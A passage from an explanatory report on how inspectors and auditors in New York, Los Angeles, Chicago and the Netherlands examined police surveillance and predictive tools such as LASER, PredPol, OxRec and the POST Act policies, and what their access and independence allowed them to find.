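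Access also differs from transparency, which concerns what the public can see. New York's inspectors learned the name of the software that police use to search social media, but left it out of their report because the police considered it sensitive. The Dutch police describe the map squares and statistical method of their Crime Anticipation System in the public Algorithm Register, but nobody can use the entry to check a forecast.

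### New York: 36 policies too vague to audit

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act became law in July 2020. It requires the police to publish "impact and use policies", each covering ten topics, such as what the tool can do, how long the police keep its data and which outside bodies can see the data. The inspector general for the police, whose office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, must check every year whether the police follow these policies.

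The police published 36 draft policies on January 11, 2021, and gave the public 45 days to comment. They received 7,819 comments, classed about 95 percent as likely spam, and said the rest were identical and sent through the websites of two advocacy groups. Commenters had pointed out that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in the drafts have no standard definition. The police deleted the terms instead of defining them, which made critics more suspicious.

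The New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Assessing NYPD's Response to the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act* (2022) found that the police had largely complied with the act, but that inspectors could not carry out the audit it required. This was possible because the act let the police comply with a general statement on each topic, and an auditor can find a violation only if a rule forbids something specific.

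In their policy on license plate readers, for example, the police wrote in one place that they kept the data for five years. In another they listed periods from one year to forever, depending on the kind of case, without explaining when a plate reading becomes part of a case. An inspector who found a seven-year-old reading could not have told whether keeping it broke the policy.

Much of the text was the same across the policies. The section on rules for using the tool was essentially identical in 83 percent of them. In all 36, the police wrote that government agencies could get access case by case, without naming any agencies. In 33, they wrote that they knew of no health and safety issues, but when the inspectors asked, they learned that the police had not looked for any. In every policy, the police also promised that their safeguards would "mitigate the risk of impartial and biased law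 enforcement," presumably meaning "partial."

The act also requires the police to report any "disparate impacts," meaning effects that fall more heavily on some groups, such as one race. As worded, the clause covers the effects of the policy, not the tool. The police read it literally and had little to report, since the law already forbids them to write a biased policy. The inspectors accepted that this reading largely complied with the act but recommended that the police describe the tools' effects anyway, as they had done in five of the 36 policies.

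One of those five was the facial recognition policy, in which the police acknowledged that some algorithms do worse with certain racial groups. They wrote that a federal study suggested human review could correct such errors, but gave no reference. When the inspectors asked for one, the police named a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its researchers had written that the interaction of machine and human was beyond the study's scope. An outsider could have made the same check only after learning which study the police meant.

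Seattle's police, by comparison, wrote 353 pages on license plate readers alone. The list of outside bodies that can see the data is more useful to an auditor than the document's length, because the auditor can compare the list with a log of who received which data.

### Records that the police did not hold

The inspectors chose two of the 36 tools or groups of tools, facial recognition and social media searches, for closer study. They interviewed the supervisors who ran them and found that the police lacked much of what an audit would need.

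New York's police run facial recognition searches through a portal operated by a federal program against drug trafficking. The police keep the request, the photograph, any altered copies and the list of possible matches. The program keeps the details of each search, including how closely each candidate resembled the photograph. The police said they could audit the searches, but they had no policy for doing so and would have had to ask the program for the records.

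The police had not recorded some other details at all. Before a search, an investigator may crop or sharpen a poor photograph, or alter the face. This is common, but under model guidelines investigators make the changes in a set order, run searches at fixed points in the process and log every step. New York's police had no such written guidelines. They made some of the changes in Microsoft Paint, and when they used Photoshop they were not required to turn on its edit log. If an altered photograph had led to the wrong man, nobody could have worked out which change had caused the error.

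Records of the social media searches were even worse. The police kept no history of what investigators had searched for and did not know whether the company did. They could not produce the company's terms of use because another city agency had arranged the purchase. In practice, a city's contract with a vendor determines how much of the vendor's data auditors will see, and the city may sign it years before anyone thinks of an audit. The inspectors asked the police to send them the data access and retention terms of every such contract, old and new.

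Their latest review, released on November 17, 2026, returned to facial recognition. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* recounts that they again concluded the police largely complied with the POST Act, and again found gaps, this time in training, oversight and record-keeping. The review includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after a facial recognition search. Williams said he was 6 feet 2 and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed. Legal Aid has counted seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), lists a change made in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology." Even if that is right, greater accuracy doesn't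 help much if officers don't check a match against the suspect's height.

### One policy for several tools

The police had grouped related tools under a single policy. For example, the policy for "situational awareness cameras" covered Digidog, a four-legged robot with cameras and microphones. The police said that many tools did the same things, that grouping them had helped meet the act's 180-day deadline, and that officers would otherwise have to learn many nearly identical policies. They also argued that the act did not require an inventory of every tool.

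The inspectors objected that under this reading the police could buy a new device, assign it to an old policy and start using it at once, although the act calls for a published draft 90 days before a new technology comes into use. They also could not check whether the grouped tools were alike, because the internal list the police showed them did not describe what each tool could do, and some entries were themselves groups.

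The police could reasonably cover two models of the same camera with one policy, but they alone decided which tools were similar, and the inspectors lacked the information to disagree. By May 2024, when the New York City Department of Investigation published *Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act*, the inspectors had set out a narrower position. The police could group tools that were substantially similar in what they did and how officers used them, provided that the policy named each one.

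The inspectors applied this test to five tools that the police had introduced in 2023 without issuing any new policies. These were a new version of the robot dog Digidog, a security robot, a device that attaches GPS trackers to moving cars, a fingerprint app and an app that shows police data about a place when an officer points a phone at it. The inspectors now disputed the principle of adding to an existing policy only for Digidog. They accepted it for the other four tools but found the additions incomplete.

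The City Council settled the matter in May 2025 with Local Law 56, which requires a policy for every distinct tool. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026), the police revised all their policies in February 2026 and have given the inspectors lists of tools and their functions. A policy for remote-controlled tactical robots now covers Digidog.

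### Drones, the gang database and the count of refusals

A detailed policy can still be wrong about what officers do. In December 2024 the inspectors examined the police department's use of drones. Under the published policy, a single technical unit was to operate and supervise every flight. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act* (2024) lists five other parts of the department that had flown drones without that unit, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division. The policy also omitted several of the drones' capabilities, such as fully autonomous flight and an attachment for breaking windows.

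The inspectors used operations manuals, purchase records and meetings with officials to show that the police department's drone policy was out of date. But they could not tell whether officers had flown drones only for the permitted purposes, because the department supplied deployment records for the Transit Bureau alone. The department had reportedly flown more than 4,000 drone missions in the previous year.

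They had looked more closely at individual records in 2023, when they investigated the Criminal Group Database, the police list of people linked to gangs and similar groups. They concluded that officers lacked adequate guidance on the criteria for adding someone and had not documented enough to justify entries or renewals. The police also had no process for telling parents when they added a child. California's auditors had found the same inadequate documentation in CalGang by checking entries against their sources, and nobody could have discovered it from a published policy.

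The police issued a new memorandum and a revised policy in October 2023. In a follow-up report two years later, the inspectors found that the rules for entering, renewing and removing names had changed considerably. But the police still needed to explain what evidence, and how much, each criterion required, and to name the outside bodies they could share the information with. Until they do, an auditor can find an entry with no evidence but will struggle to show that an entry has too little. The inspectors also asked for quarterly internal reviews of the database, which would catch bad entries sooner than an outside visit every two years.

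The New York City Charter makes obstruction visible through the inspector general's yearly count of refused requests for information. In its 2026 annual report, the New York City Department of Investigation noted that the police had provided everything requested for the five investigations then open.

This duty takes almost no effort and makes a flat refusal embarrassing. But the count of refusals covers only closed investigations and those open for more than three years, so a refusal in a slow investigation can go uncounted for years. It is also unclear how a partial answer, like the drone records from one bureau, would be counted. The count can't cover the social media searches, because the police kept no search history that they could refuse to hand over.

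### Los Angeles: open databases and missing bulletins

The Los Angeles inspectors had much more access to the daily work of the police. They opened every database connected with the programs, visited eight stations, spoke to staff at Palantir and downloaded patrol records from PredPol's site. This access let them find list entries with zero points and parked cars that the police had counted as patrols. They described the department as "very open and receptive."

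The Los Angeles Police Department stored officers' one-page bulletins on chronic offenders outside the database and had no rule on how long to keep them. When the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General asked for every bulletin since the LASER program began, one Area sent 153 and three Areas that used LASER sent none. Newton, where the program had been running since 2011, sent four and reported that it had never distributed them to officers. When the inspector general checked 101 active entries more closely, 42 bulletins were missing.

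The inspectors could not always tell why a bulletin was missing. Two of the eight stations they visited had never made any, so some of the 42 missing bulletins may never have existed. Others may have been shredded. The department set up its central database only in 2017, six years into the program, and staff had not transferred all the older records. It may now be impossible to establish, for example, how a station chose its targets in 2013.

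The bulletins mattered because they showed what officers had been told to do. Of the 16 Areas that sent bulletins, only nine had used the approved format, which warned that a bulletin alone did not justify a stop. One Area had advised officers to stop the person shown, and in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so," without making clear that they needed an independent legal reason. An Area that had thrown its bulletins away could have given the same advice without the inspectors knowing, and a person stopped because of one of those bulletins could not prove it in court.

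The inspectors recommended requiring all stations to keep their bulletins. Each bulletin holds a person's photograph, address and alleged gang, so keeping it forever means keeping a profile of someone who may have done nothing wrong for ten years. The department could address this concern by ending officers' access to old bulletins and saving them for auditors and courts.

The third program that the Board of Police Commissioners had asked the inspectors to review was ELUCD, a company that surveys people through advertisements on their phones and computers. It asks whether they feel safe in their neighborhood, trust the police and have confidence in their police department, and turns the answers into a score from 100 to 900. The police had asked for $500,000 to pay for the service, but the city's budget did not include it. ELUCD kept surveying Los Angeles at its own expense and occasionally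 sent the police a weekly report.

The company answered the inspectors' questions about privacy and gave them a sample report based on about 20,000 surveys. It did not share the data, which the inspectors would have needed to check whether the score was meaningful, and the review went no further. People who answer a questionnaire in a phone advertisement may differ greatly from their neighbors. For example, if most people who distrust the police dismiss the advertisement, the score will be too high, and the weekly reports will not show the error.

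Without a contract, neither the police nor the inspectors had an obvious right to ELUCD's data. But the commissioners wanted the review done before the police made any commitment, when a buyer has the most power over a seller. They could have made access for the inspector general a condition of any deal.

PredPol supplied its data, but the data left some questions open. The inspectors could not explain visits of more than ten hours. They considered a GPS fault and a mix-up between patrol cars but could confirm neither, and they would probably have needed an engineer with access to the tracking system to settle it. They did not describe examining the software's code, so they trusted that the red boxes were the ones the formula should have produced.

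### The Netherlands: checking the safeguards, then the sums

The Dutch Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 using a standard set of questions. These covered who is responsible for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, and ordinary computer security such as passwords. All four areas included ethical questions, for example about discrimination. Three of the nine algorithms met every basic requirement.

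Auditors could find several failures through interviews and paperwork. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine organizations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for passports had outsourced the software that judges whether a photograph is good enough, and could not independently verify that it judged correctly. The software may have worked well, but the office had no way of knowing because, much like the New York police with their social media searches, it had bought a tool it could not inspect.

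The police's Crime Anticipation System failed on several counts, and one was that nobody checked it for bias. The system divided each police district into squares of 125 by 125 meters. For every square it counted two things over 12 weeks. One was the number of incidents of a particular type of crime in or near the square, and the other was the number of known suspects for that type of crime who lived nearby. It then combined them by logistic regression, a standard way to turn several numbers into a probability. In its simplest form the calculation is

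$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)}}$$

where *x*₁ is the number of incidents, *x*₂ is the number of suspects, and *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are weights estimated from past crimes.

Suppose two squares each have three burglaries, but ten known suspects live near the first and two near the second. With invented weights of −4 for the baseline, 0.3 per burglary and 0.1 per suspect, the formula gives the first square a risk of 11 percent and the second 5 percent. Whether that is fair depends on how people become "known suspects." If ten burglars really do live near the first square, the higher figure is useful. But if officers simply question more people there, the formula will send even more officers to the neighborhood because officers have been there before.

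To check this, the police could have grouped the squares by the number of known suspects nearby and compared the forecast risk with the burglaries that followed. If squares with many suspects had forecasts of 11 percent but burglaries only 5 percent of the time, the model would have been overrating them. This test requires only the forecasts and the crime reports, not the code. It would miss crimes that victims don't report, a problem the police themselves listed in the register as a disadvantage of the system. The Court found only that the police weren't checking, not that the system was biased.

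The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) tested a model's results when it investigated OxRec, the probation service's tool for estimating how likely someone is to reoffend. Its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reports that the software had mixed up the formulas for prisoners and suspects since the service introduced it in 2018, and that it also contained wrong figures. The Inspectorate calculated that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of the service's recommendations, though DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) gave the share as 20 percent. The service uses OxRec about 44,000 times a year, so a quarter would be about 11,000 people.

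A swap like this is hard to notice from the results. Suppose a set of answers should give 30 percent for a prisoner and 20 percent for a suspect. With the formulas reversed, the prisoner gets 20 percent and the suspect 30. Both numbers look reasonable, so even a probation officer who reads hundreds of them won't notice the error. Most of OxRec's errors understated people's risk, especially for drug users and people with serious mental illness. That should have shown up in the reoffending figures, but the service did not monitor the tool closely enough, and the errors went unnoticed for years.

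The inspectors also found problems unrelated to the arithmetic. The data behind the model were old, and DutchNews.nl reported that they came from Swedish prisoners. The service told its staff that their judgment was about as reliable as "flipping a coin," which would discourage them from questioning a strange result. The model also used income and a score for the person's neighborhood. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers this forbidden in principle unless an organization can justify the need and takes extra precautions, and the probation service had done neither. Researchers had warned the justice ministry about the neighborhood data in 2020. According to DutchNews.nl, the service's director, Jessica Westerik, said there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to treat both factors as relevant.

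Westerik also said it was very unlikely that the errors had led to anyone's early release or to a longer sentence. She may be right, since judges have other information. But the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not investigate how often probation officers and judges had followed the wrong advice, so nobody has the figures to support or refute her. To find out, the inspectors would have needed the advice and court decisions in a sample of cases, but not access to the model.

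### One auditor with the code, another with the logs

The table compares two hypothetical auditors in each city and shows which of them would have caught the main failures. The code auditor can read all the software but cannot see records or meet anyone. The records auditor can read every log and question any member of staff but cannot see the software. Both can read whatever the police have published.

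| Place | Failure | Code auditor | Records auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | People with zero points on the offender list | No | Yes |
| Los Angeles | Parked cars counted as patrol | In part | Yes |
| Chicago | Risk scores left unchanged for 29 months | No | Yes |
| Chicago | Gunshot victims without a score | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago | Commanders who took a score as a sign of gang membership | No | Yes |
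| Chicago | Evidence of gun crime after only one gunshot alert in ten | No | Yes |
| New York | Contract target that ignored false alarms | No | Only if someone mentioned it |
| New York | Edits to photographs that nobody logged | No | Yes |
| New York | Drone flights by units outside the policy | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | No check of the Crime Anticipation System for bias | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Swapped formulas in OxRec | Yes, given the correct formulas | Only by tracking who reoffended |
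| Netherlands | Neighborhood and income data in OxRec | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Staff told that their judgment was like a coin flip | No | Yes |

The records auditor would have caught 11 of the 13 failures, and the code auditor would have caught three. The code auditor could also have seen that the Los Angeles dashboard counted cars that were not in service, but not that some of those cars were parked at police stations. The chronic offender list had hardly any code to read, because its points were on a paper checklist and analysts ignored it when they saw fit. Both auditors would probably have missed New York's contract target, which was in neither the software nor the logs. The comptroller's staff found it by reading the contract.

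The American auditors worked mostly from records, documents and interviews, so they mostly found failures that show up there, and this score may understate how much code matters. Chicago's risk model could have had an error like OxRec's without anyone knowing, because only the research institute could run the formula. Among these audits, inspectors are known to have recalculated a model's results only in the OxRec investigation, and they found an error that had affected thousands of people a year.

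The records auditor could eventually have found the OxRec error by counting how many people in each risk group reoffended. But OxRec forecasts one or two years ahead, so the count could not have revealed anything until the service had used the wrong formulas for at least a year. Even then, it would have shown only that something was wrong with the scores, not whether the cause was the swap or the old Swedish data.

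A third method is faster and needs no code. An auditor invents a few people, works out their scores by hand from the correct formulas, then enters each person's 13 characteristics into the software and compares the results. For OxRec this might have taken an afternoon. The method works only if someone has written down what the software was supposed to calculate and the auditor is allowed to use the software.

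## Independence and the power to act on findings

Anyone with access to OxRec might have found its swapped formulas in an afternoon, but the public would have heard about them only if that person was free to publish. An auditor's independence also depends on who appoints and funds them, whether they can choose what to audit, and whether they gain something when the tool looks good.

### Appointment, money, subject and publication

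| Auditor | Who appoints the head | Who picks the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police inspector general | Works under five police commissioners, whom the mayor appoints | The commissioners or the inspector general, but the commissioners can stop an audit |
| Chicago inspector general | The mayor, with the City Council's approval | The inspector general |
| New York inspector general for the police | The city's commissioner of investigation, whom the mayor appoints | The office, apart from a yearly check that the POST Act requires |
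| New York City comptroller | Voters elect the comptroller | The comptroller |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The government appoints members for life, from a list that the lower house of parliament draws up | The Court |

The Los Angeles inspector general has the least formal independence. According to the City of Los Angeles' *Los Angeles Police Commission Inspector General* (2024), a job notice, the inspector general works under the direction of the Board of Police Commissioners, which the city charter makes the head of the police department. The inspector general is therefore outside the chief's chain of command but answers to the people in charge of the department. The commissioners can order an audit by majority vote, and they can vote to stop one that the inspector general has started. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2021) told a commission in San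 José that a vote to stop an investigation must take place in public session, which makes it hard for the board to end one without public notice.

Los Angeles voters may have just removed the board's power to stop the inspector general's investigations. The Los Angeles City Council's *City Ethics, Elections, and Governance. Charter Amendment* (2026), on the ballot on November 3, 2026, proposed to "increase the authority" of the inspector general, among other changes. Bennett (2026), in *All 8 LA city ballot measures are passing. Here’s what changes*, reported that it was passing in early results. The amended section on the inspector general seems to add no wording, so the extra authority probably comes from deleting a limit, and the board's power to stop investigations is the most obvious one.

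Members of the Dutch Court of Audit have far more security. Under the constitution they serve until retirement age, and only the Supreme Court can remove them. New York's arrangement is weaker than it looks in the table, because in April 2026 both the commissioner of investigation and the inspector general for the police were acting officials. An acting official who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the mayor, whether or not that affects their work.

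All five offices get their money from government budgets, and a government that dislikes a report can cut that office's budget the next year. Chicago's municipal code guards against this by giving the inspector general a minimum share of the city's spending.

Whoever chooses an audit's subject also decides what the public will not learn from it. The Los Angeles commissioners left license plate readers and video systems out of their motion, although their July 2018 meeting had covered both. Courthouse News reported that Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith said the audit would determine the programs' impact on communities of color, but the inspectors had the records to determine only part of that impact.

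The right to publish matters even for information that isn't an audit finding. The Los Angeles police stopped issuing their lists of chronic offenders in August 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the public did not learn this until March 2019, the month the inspectors reported. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had asked for the audit, told MuckRock that she had not known the lists had stopped.

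These formal protections do not reliably predict how much an auditor finds. The Los Angeles inspectors had the fewest protections but produced the most detailed account of any of the tools, while the Dutch Court of Audit devoted one ninth of a report to the police's crime map. Time and access probably mattered more in these cases. But nobody outside the Los Angeles office can know whether its staff avoided a subject because the commissioners would have disliked it, and better protection would remove that doubt.

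### Evaluators with a stake

Justice & Security Strategies helped the Los Angeles police design LASER, then evaluated it. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General knew of no other evaluations. Between August 2010 and September 2018, the police spent $899,551 on LASER, mostly from federal grants. They paid the firm $413,142 of that, or 46 percent, which was two and a half times what they spent on staff salaries. The payments covered all of the firm's work, so they don't show that the police paid for a favorable evaluation.

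The federal grant program required each police department to choose a research partner. A partner that works with the analysts for years will understand a program better than someone who visits with a checklist. But that partner is also evaluating a program it helped build, and its future contracts may depend on what it finds.

An evaluator with a stake in a program can give a distorted picture of its results without lying. Suppose a program does nothing, and an honest firm tests six measures of crime, each with a 5 percent chance of seeming to improve by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one will look like a success is about one in four. The firm then has to choose which measure to put first in its summary. In January 2018 Justice & Security Strategies sent out a summary that led with the fall in homicides in the Newton Area, though its researchers had found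 no significant change in gun crime, the target of the LASER program. The figures were from 2011 and 2012. The police had since expanded LASER to 11 more Areas, but the summary included no results from them.

Chicago is a useful comparison because federal grants paid for research there too. RAND, which had no part in building Chicago's risk model, evaluated the program and found no detectable benefit. The model's builders seem unlikely to have highlighted that result. Both they and RAND received federal money, so the difference seems to come more from having a stake in the model than from who paid for the research.

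PredPol's founders disclosed their stake when they published their trial. According to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, still asked the police commissioners in April 2019 to reject the research because Jeff Brantingham, an anthropology professor there, had co-created the software and then evaluated it. The students had reason to be wary, but the trial paper included enough figures for readers to check its main claim, unlike the firm's summary of LASER.

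Some stakes are less direct. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* describes the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University's law school that advises police on rules for new technology. According to the coalition, ShotSpotter helps fund the nonprofit, ShotSpotter's chief executive sits on its board, and the company has cited its research in a lawsuit against journalists. The coalition fiercely opposes the nonprofit, and its account does not show that the research is wrong. But a city council that treats the research as an outside opinion ought to know about the board seat.

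Oversight is least independent when an organization rates its own systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 government organizations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The police reported the most, 23. The organizations rated most of their systems "minimal risk". In *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned of "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk" because a higher rating brings extra requirements.

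An incentive does not prove that anyone gave a false rating. About two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and many of those probably do carry little risk. Other survey answers give more reason for doubt. The organizations had not weighed benefits against risks for more than half of their systems, and they did not know whether 35 percent of the systems in use were working as hoped. Yet they reported that 82 of the 141 systems they had abandoned performed as well as expected or better. They may have dropped good systems for lack of staff, as some said, but no outsider had checked.

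### A paid evaluator with full access, an independent auditor with little

The table gives a guess at what two hypothetical reviewers of each tool would have done about eight failures that the real audits and their critics found. One is a paid evaluator who helped build the tool, earns fees from it and can see every record. The other is an independent auditor who has no stake in the tool and can publish anything, but sees only policies, contracts and data that are already public.

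| Failure | Paid evaluator | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: people with zero points on the offender list | Would see it and probably treat it as unfinished data entry | Could not see it |
| Los Angeles: parked cars counted as patrol | Would see it and probably correct the dashboard | Could not see it |
| Los Angeles: credit to LASER for Newton's fall in homicides, with no allowance for chance | Would have a reason not to raise it | Could publish it from crime figures |
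| Chicago: risk scores left unchanged for 29 months | Would know, and probably ask for money for an update | Could only suspect it |
| New York: contract target that ignored false alarms | Would gain by leaving it alone | Could publish it from the contract |
| New York: the same text in most surveillance policies | Would have no reason to look | Could publish it |
| Netherlands: swapped formulas in OxRec | Would find it with a simple test and probably fix it | Could not see it |
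| Netherlands: neighborhood data in OxRec | Would probably defend it as a good predictor | Could publish it, as researchers warned the ministry in 2020 |

On these guesses, the independent auditor publishes four of the eight failures, while the paid evaluator publishes none but gets perhaps three corrected. This may underestimate the paid evaluator, because the researchers who evaluated LASER did mention four inconvenient trends in a footnote.

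A suspect whom OxRec misjudges benefits more from an unannounced fix than from an independent report that never mentions the formulas. But the fix does not help people the tool misjudged earlier, because they will never learn of an error they could appeal. The four failures the independent auditor found all concern how officials designed, described or justified a tool, which insiders have the least reason to question.

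In Chicago, RAND had both wide access and no stake in the model, but its evaluations came out late.

### The power to find and the power to compel

Inspectors general cannot give the police orders, but the one in Los Angeles reports to a board of commissioners that can, because it sets the department's policy. Because of this close relationship, the board can stop an audit, but it can also act on the findings more directly. New York's inspector general has to persuade the police to act or hope the City Council passes a law, as it did when it required a policy for every surveillance tool.

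The comptroller can refuse to register a contract only on certain grounds. The grounds Brad Lander gave for the ShotSpotter renewal did not include his own auditors' findings.

New York keeps the best record of what happens to recommendations. According to the New York City Department of Investigation, the inspector general's office had made 275 recommendations to the police by the end of 2025, on everything from body cameras to overtime:

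| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 159 | 58% |
| Partly implemented | 27 | 10% |
| Accepted in principle, not yet implemented | 26 | 9% |
| Under consideration | 7 | 3% |
| Rejected | 47 | 17% |
| No longer applicable | 9 | 3% |

The department's acting commissioner, Christopher Ryan, put the success rate at more than 75 percent, which is right only if it includes recommendations that the police have promised to carry out but haven't yet. Some of the work has been slow. At least one of the 21 recommendations the police finished during the latest yearly review came from a 2015 report on lawsuits.

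A tally like this gives every recommendation the same weight. If an auditor tells the police to stop using a tool, date the entries, train the staff and publish a list, and they do everything except stop, the tally shows 75 percent implemented. The office also counts a rule change as implementation. It marked its advice on reviewing executives' social media posts as implemented once the police had rewritten their administrative guide, but only a later inspection could show whether anyone follows the new rules.

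The record for surveillance tools is less favorable than the overall total. Of the 17 recommendations in the 2023 report on the Criminal Group Database, the police accepted 11, rejected five (29 percent) and left one open. They accepted all 13 in the follow-up report. The comptroller's advice on ShotSpotter fared worse than the recommendations in either report.

### What happened to each tool

| Tool | Audit | Outcome | Reason that officials gave |
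|---|---|---|---|
| Operation LASER | March 2019 | Police ended it on April 10, 2019 | Inconsistent data |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | March 2019 | Police dropped it in April 2020 | Cost, during the pandemic |
| Chicago risk scores | 2020 | Police had already ended them on November 1, 2019 | RAND's review |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | 2021 | The city let the contract end in September 2024 | The mayor's campaign promise |
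| Crime Anticipation System | 2022 | Dutch police phased it out from December 1, 2025 | The police's own evaluation |
| Criminal Group Database | 2023 | New York police still use it, under revised rules | |
| ShotSpotter in New York | 2024 | Police renewed the contract in February 2025 | Faster response |

LASER is the only program that ended soon after its audit. The inspectors reported on March 12, 2019, and on April 5 Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners in a memo that officers would stop using the chronic offender bulletins. The board met on April 9, and the next day Moore and other police leaders ended LASER altogether. Josh Rubenstein, the department's chief spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the leaders wanted to reassess the data because "it was inconsistent," which was the inspectors' main complaint.

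The audit and the coalition's campaign both deserve credit. The police had suspended the offender list the previous August, after the campaign and the public meeting but before the inspectors had found anything. The coalition was also suing the city for records, with a trial due that summer. The campaign put pressure on the police, and the inspectors gave the chief a reason he could state without conceding that the program was unjust.

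The same audit covered PredPol, and the board discussed it at the same meeting, but the tool lasted another year. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the police couldn't suspend their location-based tools until they had finished revising them. Moore replied that dropping PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. The board could have ordered a pause, but it only asked the department to report back. In October it held a vote that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Abolish Carceral Technologies* describes as "legitimizing Predpol," and the coalition demanded that the board annul it.

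The Los Angeles Police Department ended its use of PredPol in a memo dated April 15, 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, Moore attributed the decision to the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts, while Hamid Khan, a coalition organizer, credited the coalition's campaign. The inspector general's office had reported a year earlier that the department was getting PredPol free. But according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), Moore said keeping it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so presumably the company was about to charge. Both accounts could be partly true, since a police chief who has to cut spending will find it easier to cut a tool that has no measurable effect and many opponents.

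In the Netherlands, more than three years passed between the audit and the phase-out. The Court of Audit had criticized the police for not checking their crime map for bias. The police's entry in the Algorithm Register describes a human rights assessment of the map and a yearly review of its risks, but it does not mention the Court, and it is unclear whether the audit prompted these safeguards. In Chicago, the inspector general made no recommendation on whether to keep ShotSpotter. The decision fell to Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on ending the contract and let it lapse, although most of the City Council had voted to keep the system.

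### Repair or abolition

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked for the Los Angeles audit and then rejected it, calling on the police to stop "legitimizing harmful predictive policing programs by attempting to 'reform' them." Khan had already told the commissioners, before the audit began, that anything short of dismantling the programs would be "smoke and mirrors."

Part of the coalition's case is the moral claim that police should not pick out people and neighborhoods for suspicion on the basis of past policing, however carefully they do it. An audit cannot settle that claim, because even if the imaginary town's officers started spending the full 15 minutes in every marked block and logged each visit correctly, a resident who objected to the patrols on those grounds would still object.

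The coalition also makes the testable prediction that the police will respond to an audit by fixing the faults it lists and bringing back the same program in a more defensible form. Its essay gives examples of reform. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and its slogan to "Data-Driven Community Policing." The Los Angeles police invited Brian Hofer, who runs a nonprofit that promotes laws on surveillance technology, to present his model, which requires police to get approval for new tools. He had told them privately that no proposal had ever been permanently rejected under it, and the police later included his ideas in a request for $213 million.

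Some of the essay's other figures are less reliable. The essay reports that a fifth of the chronic offenders had no prior arrests or police contact. The inspectors found that a similar share, 18 percent, had zero points, but most of those people had probably never been scored. The essay also reports that nearly half of those targeted were Black, but the inspectors found 31 percent among the active names.

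The inspectors recommended corrections. Their advice on the offender program applied only "to the extent" that the department continued with one, so they did not argue that it should. They thought some of the local changes might work better than the original design if the department wrote down the rules and checked that staff followed them. They also recommended rules that would have helped a person wrongly listed in Newton a good deal. Police would tell people they were on a list and let them appeal, set no minimum number of names, record the date and reason for each entry, and seek independent evaluations.

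The successor, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, appeared in April 2020, the month PredPol ended. Most of what is known about its likeness to LASER comes from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had read the police handbook. The coalition (2020) wrote to the commissioners that the handbook replaced "hot spots" with "micro geographic locations" but kept the idea. It added that the police had again consulted Craig Uchida, who had co-written an evaluation of LASER, for research on such places. Inverse also judged that the program took much of its groundwork from LASER.

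The inspectors had suggested that a narrower program might cover only high-risk people on parole or probation whose terms allowed searches. By the coalition's account, the new program drew on everyone on parole, probation or supervised release, and everyone with a warrant or a past conviction. If that is accurate, the police adopted the suggestion without the limits that made it narrow. They did drop the list of 12 names and the bulletins, along with the rule that gave people points each time officers stopped them.

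The coalition's prediction seems largely right about the approach but less right about the details, some of which mattered to the people affected. The inspectors' case depends on whether the new program keeps dated entries, reasons and results, which the coalition's letter does not cover. Those records could let the next auditor measure what the inspectors were unable to measure in 2019.

The coalition itself has used such measurements. In the same letter, it cited the inspector general's 2019 audit of the suspicious activity reporting program, which collects tips about possible terrorism, to show that 51 percent of the reports were unfounded. Similarly, in New York, the G.A.N.G.S. Coalition's *GANGS Coalition Responds to NYPD-IG Gang Policing Report* (2025) pressed for Intro 798, a City Council bill that would abolish the gang database, by citing a report that recommended fixing it.

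Los Angeles ended LASER without such a law. The chief made the decision himself and could replace the program the same way. Santa Cruz, California, stopped its predictive policing pilot in 2017 and banned the practice in June 2020, so the law would have to change before a later police chief could bring it back. Los Angeles may soon be able to pass a similar ban. The Los Angeles City Council's *City Police Department. Charter Amendment* (2026), another of the November measures ahead in early results, would expand the council's authority to set police policy by ordinance.

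Getting problems corrected requires repeated audits. New York's inspectors must review the police department's surveillance policies every year. In its *Letter on Inspector General Audit of SAR Program* (2021), the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition complained that the Los Angeles office had not kept up its audits of suspicious activity reports, the most recent of which covered 2016 and 2017. The coalition was asking for an audit even though it wanted the program abolished.

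## Access and independence in the oversight of AI developers

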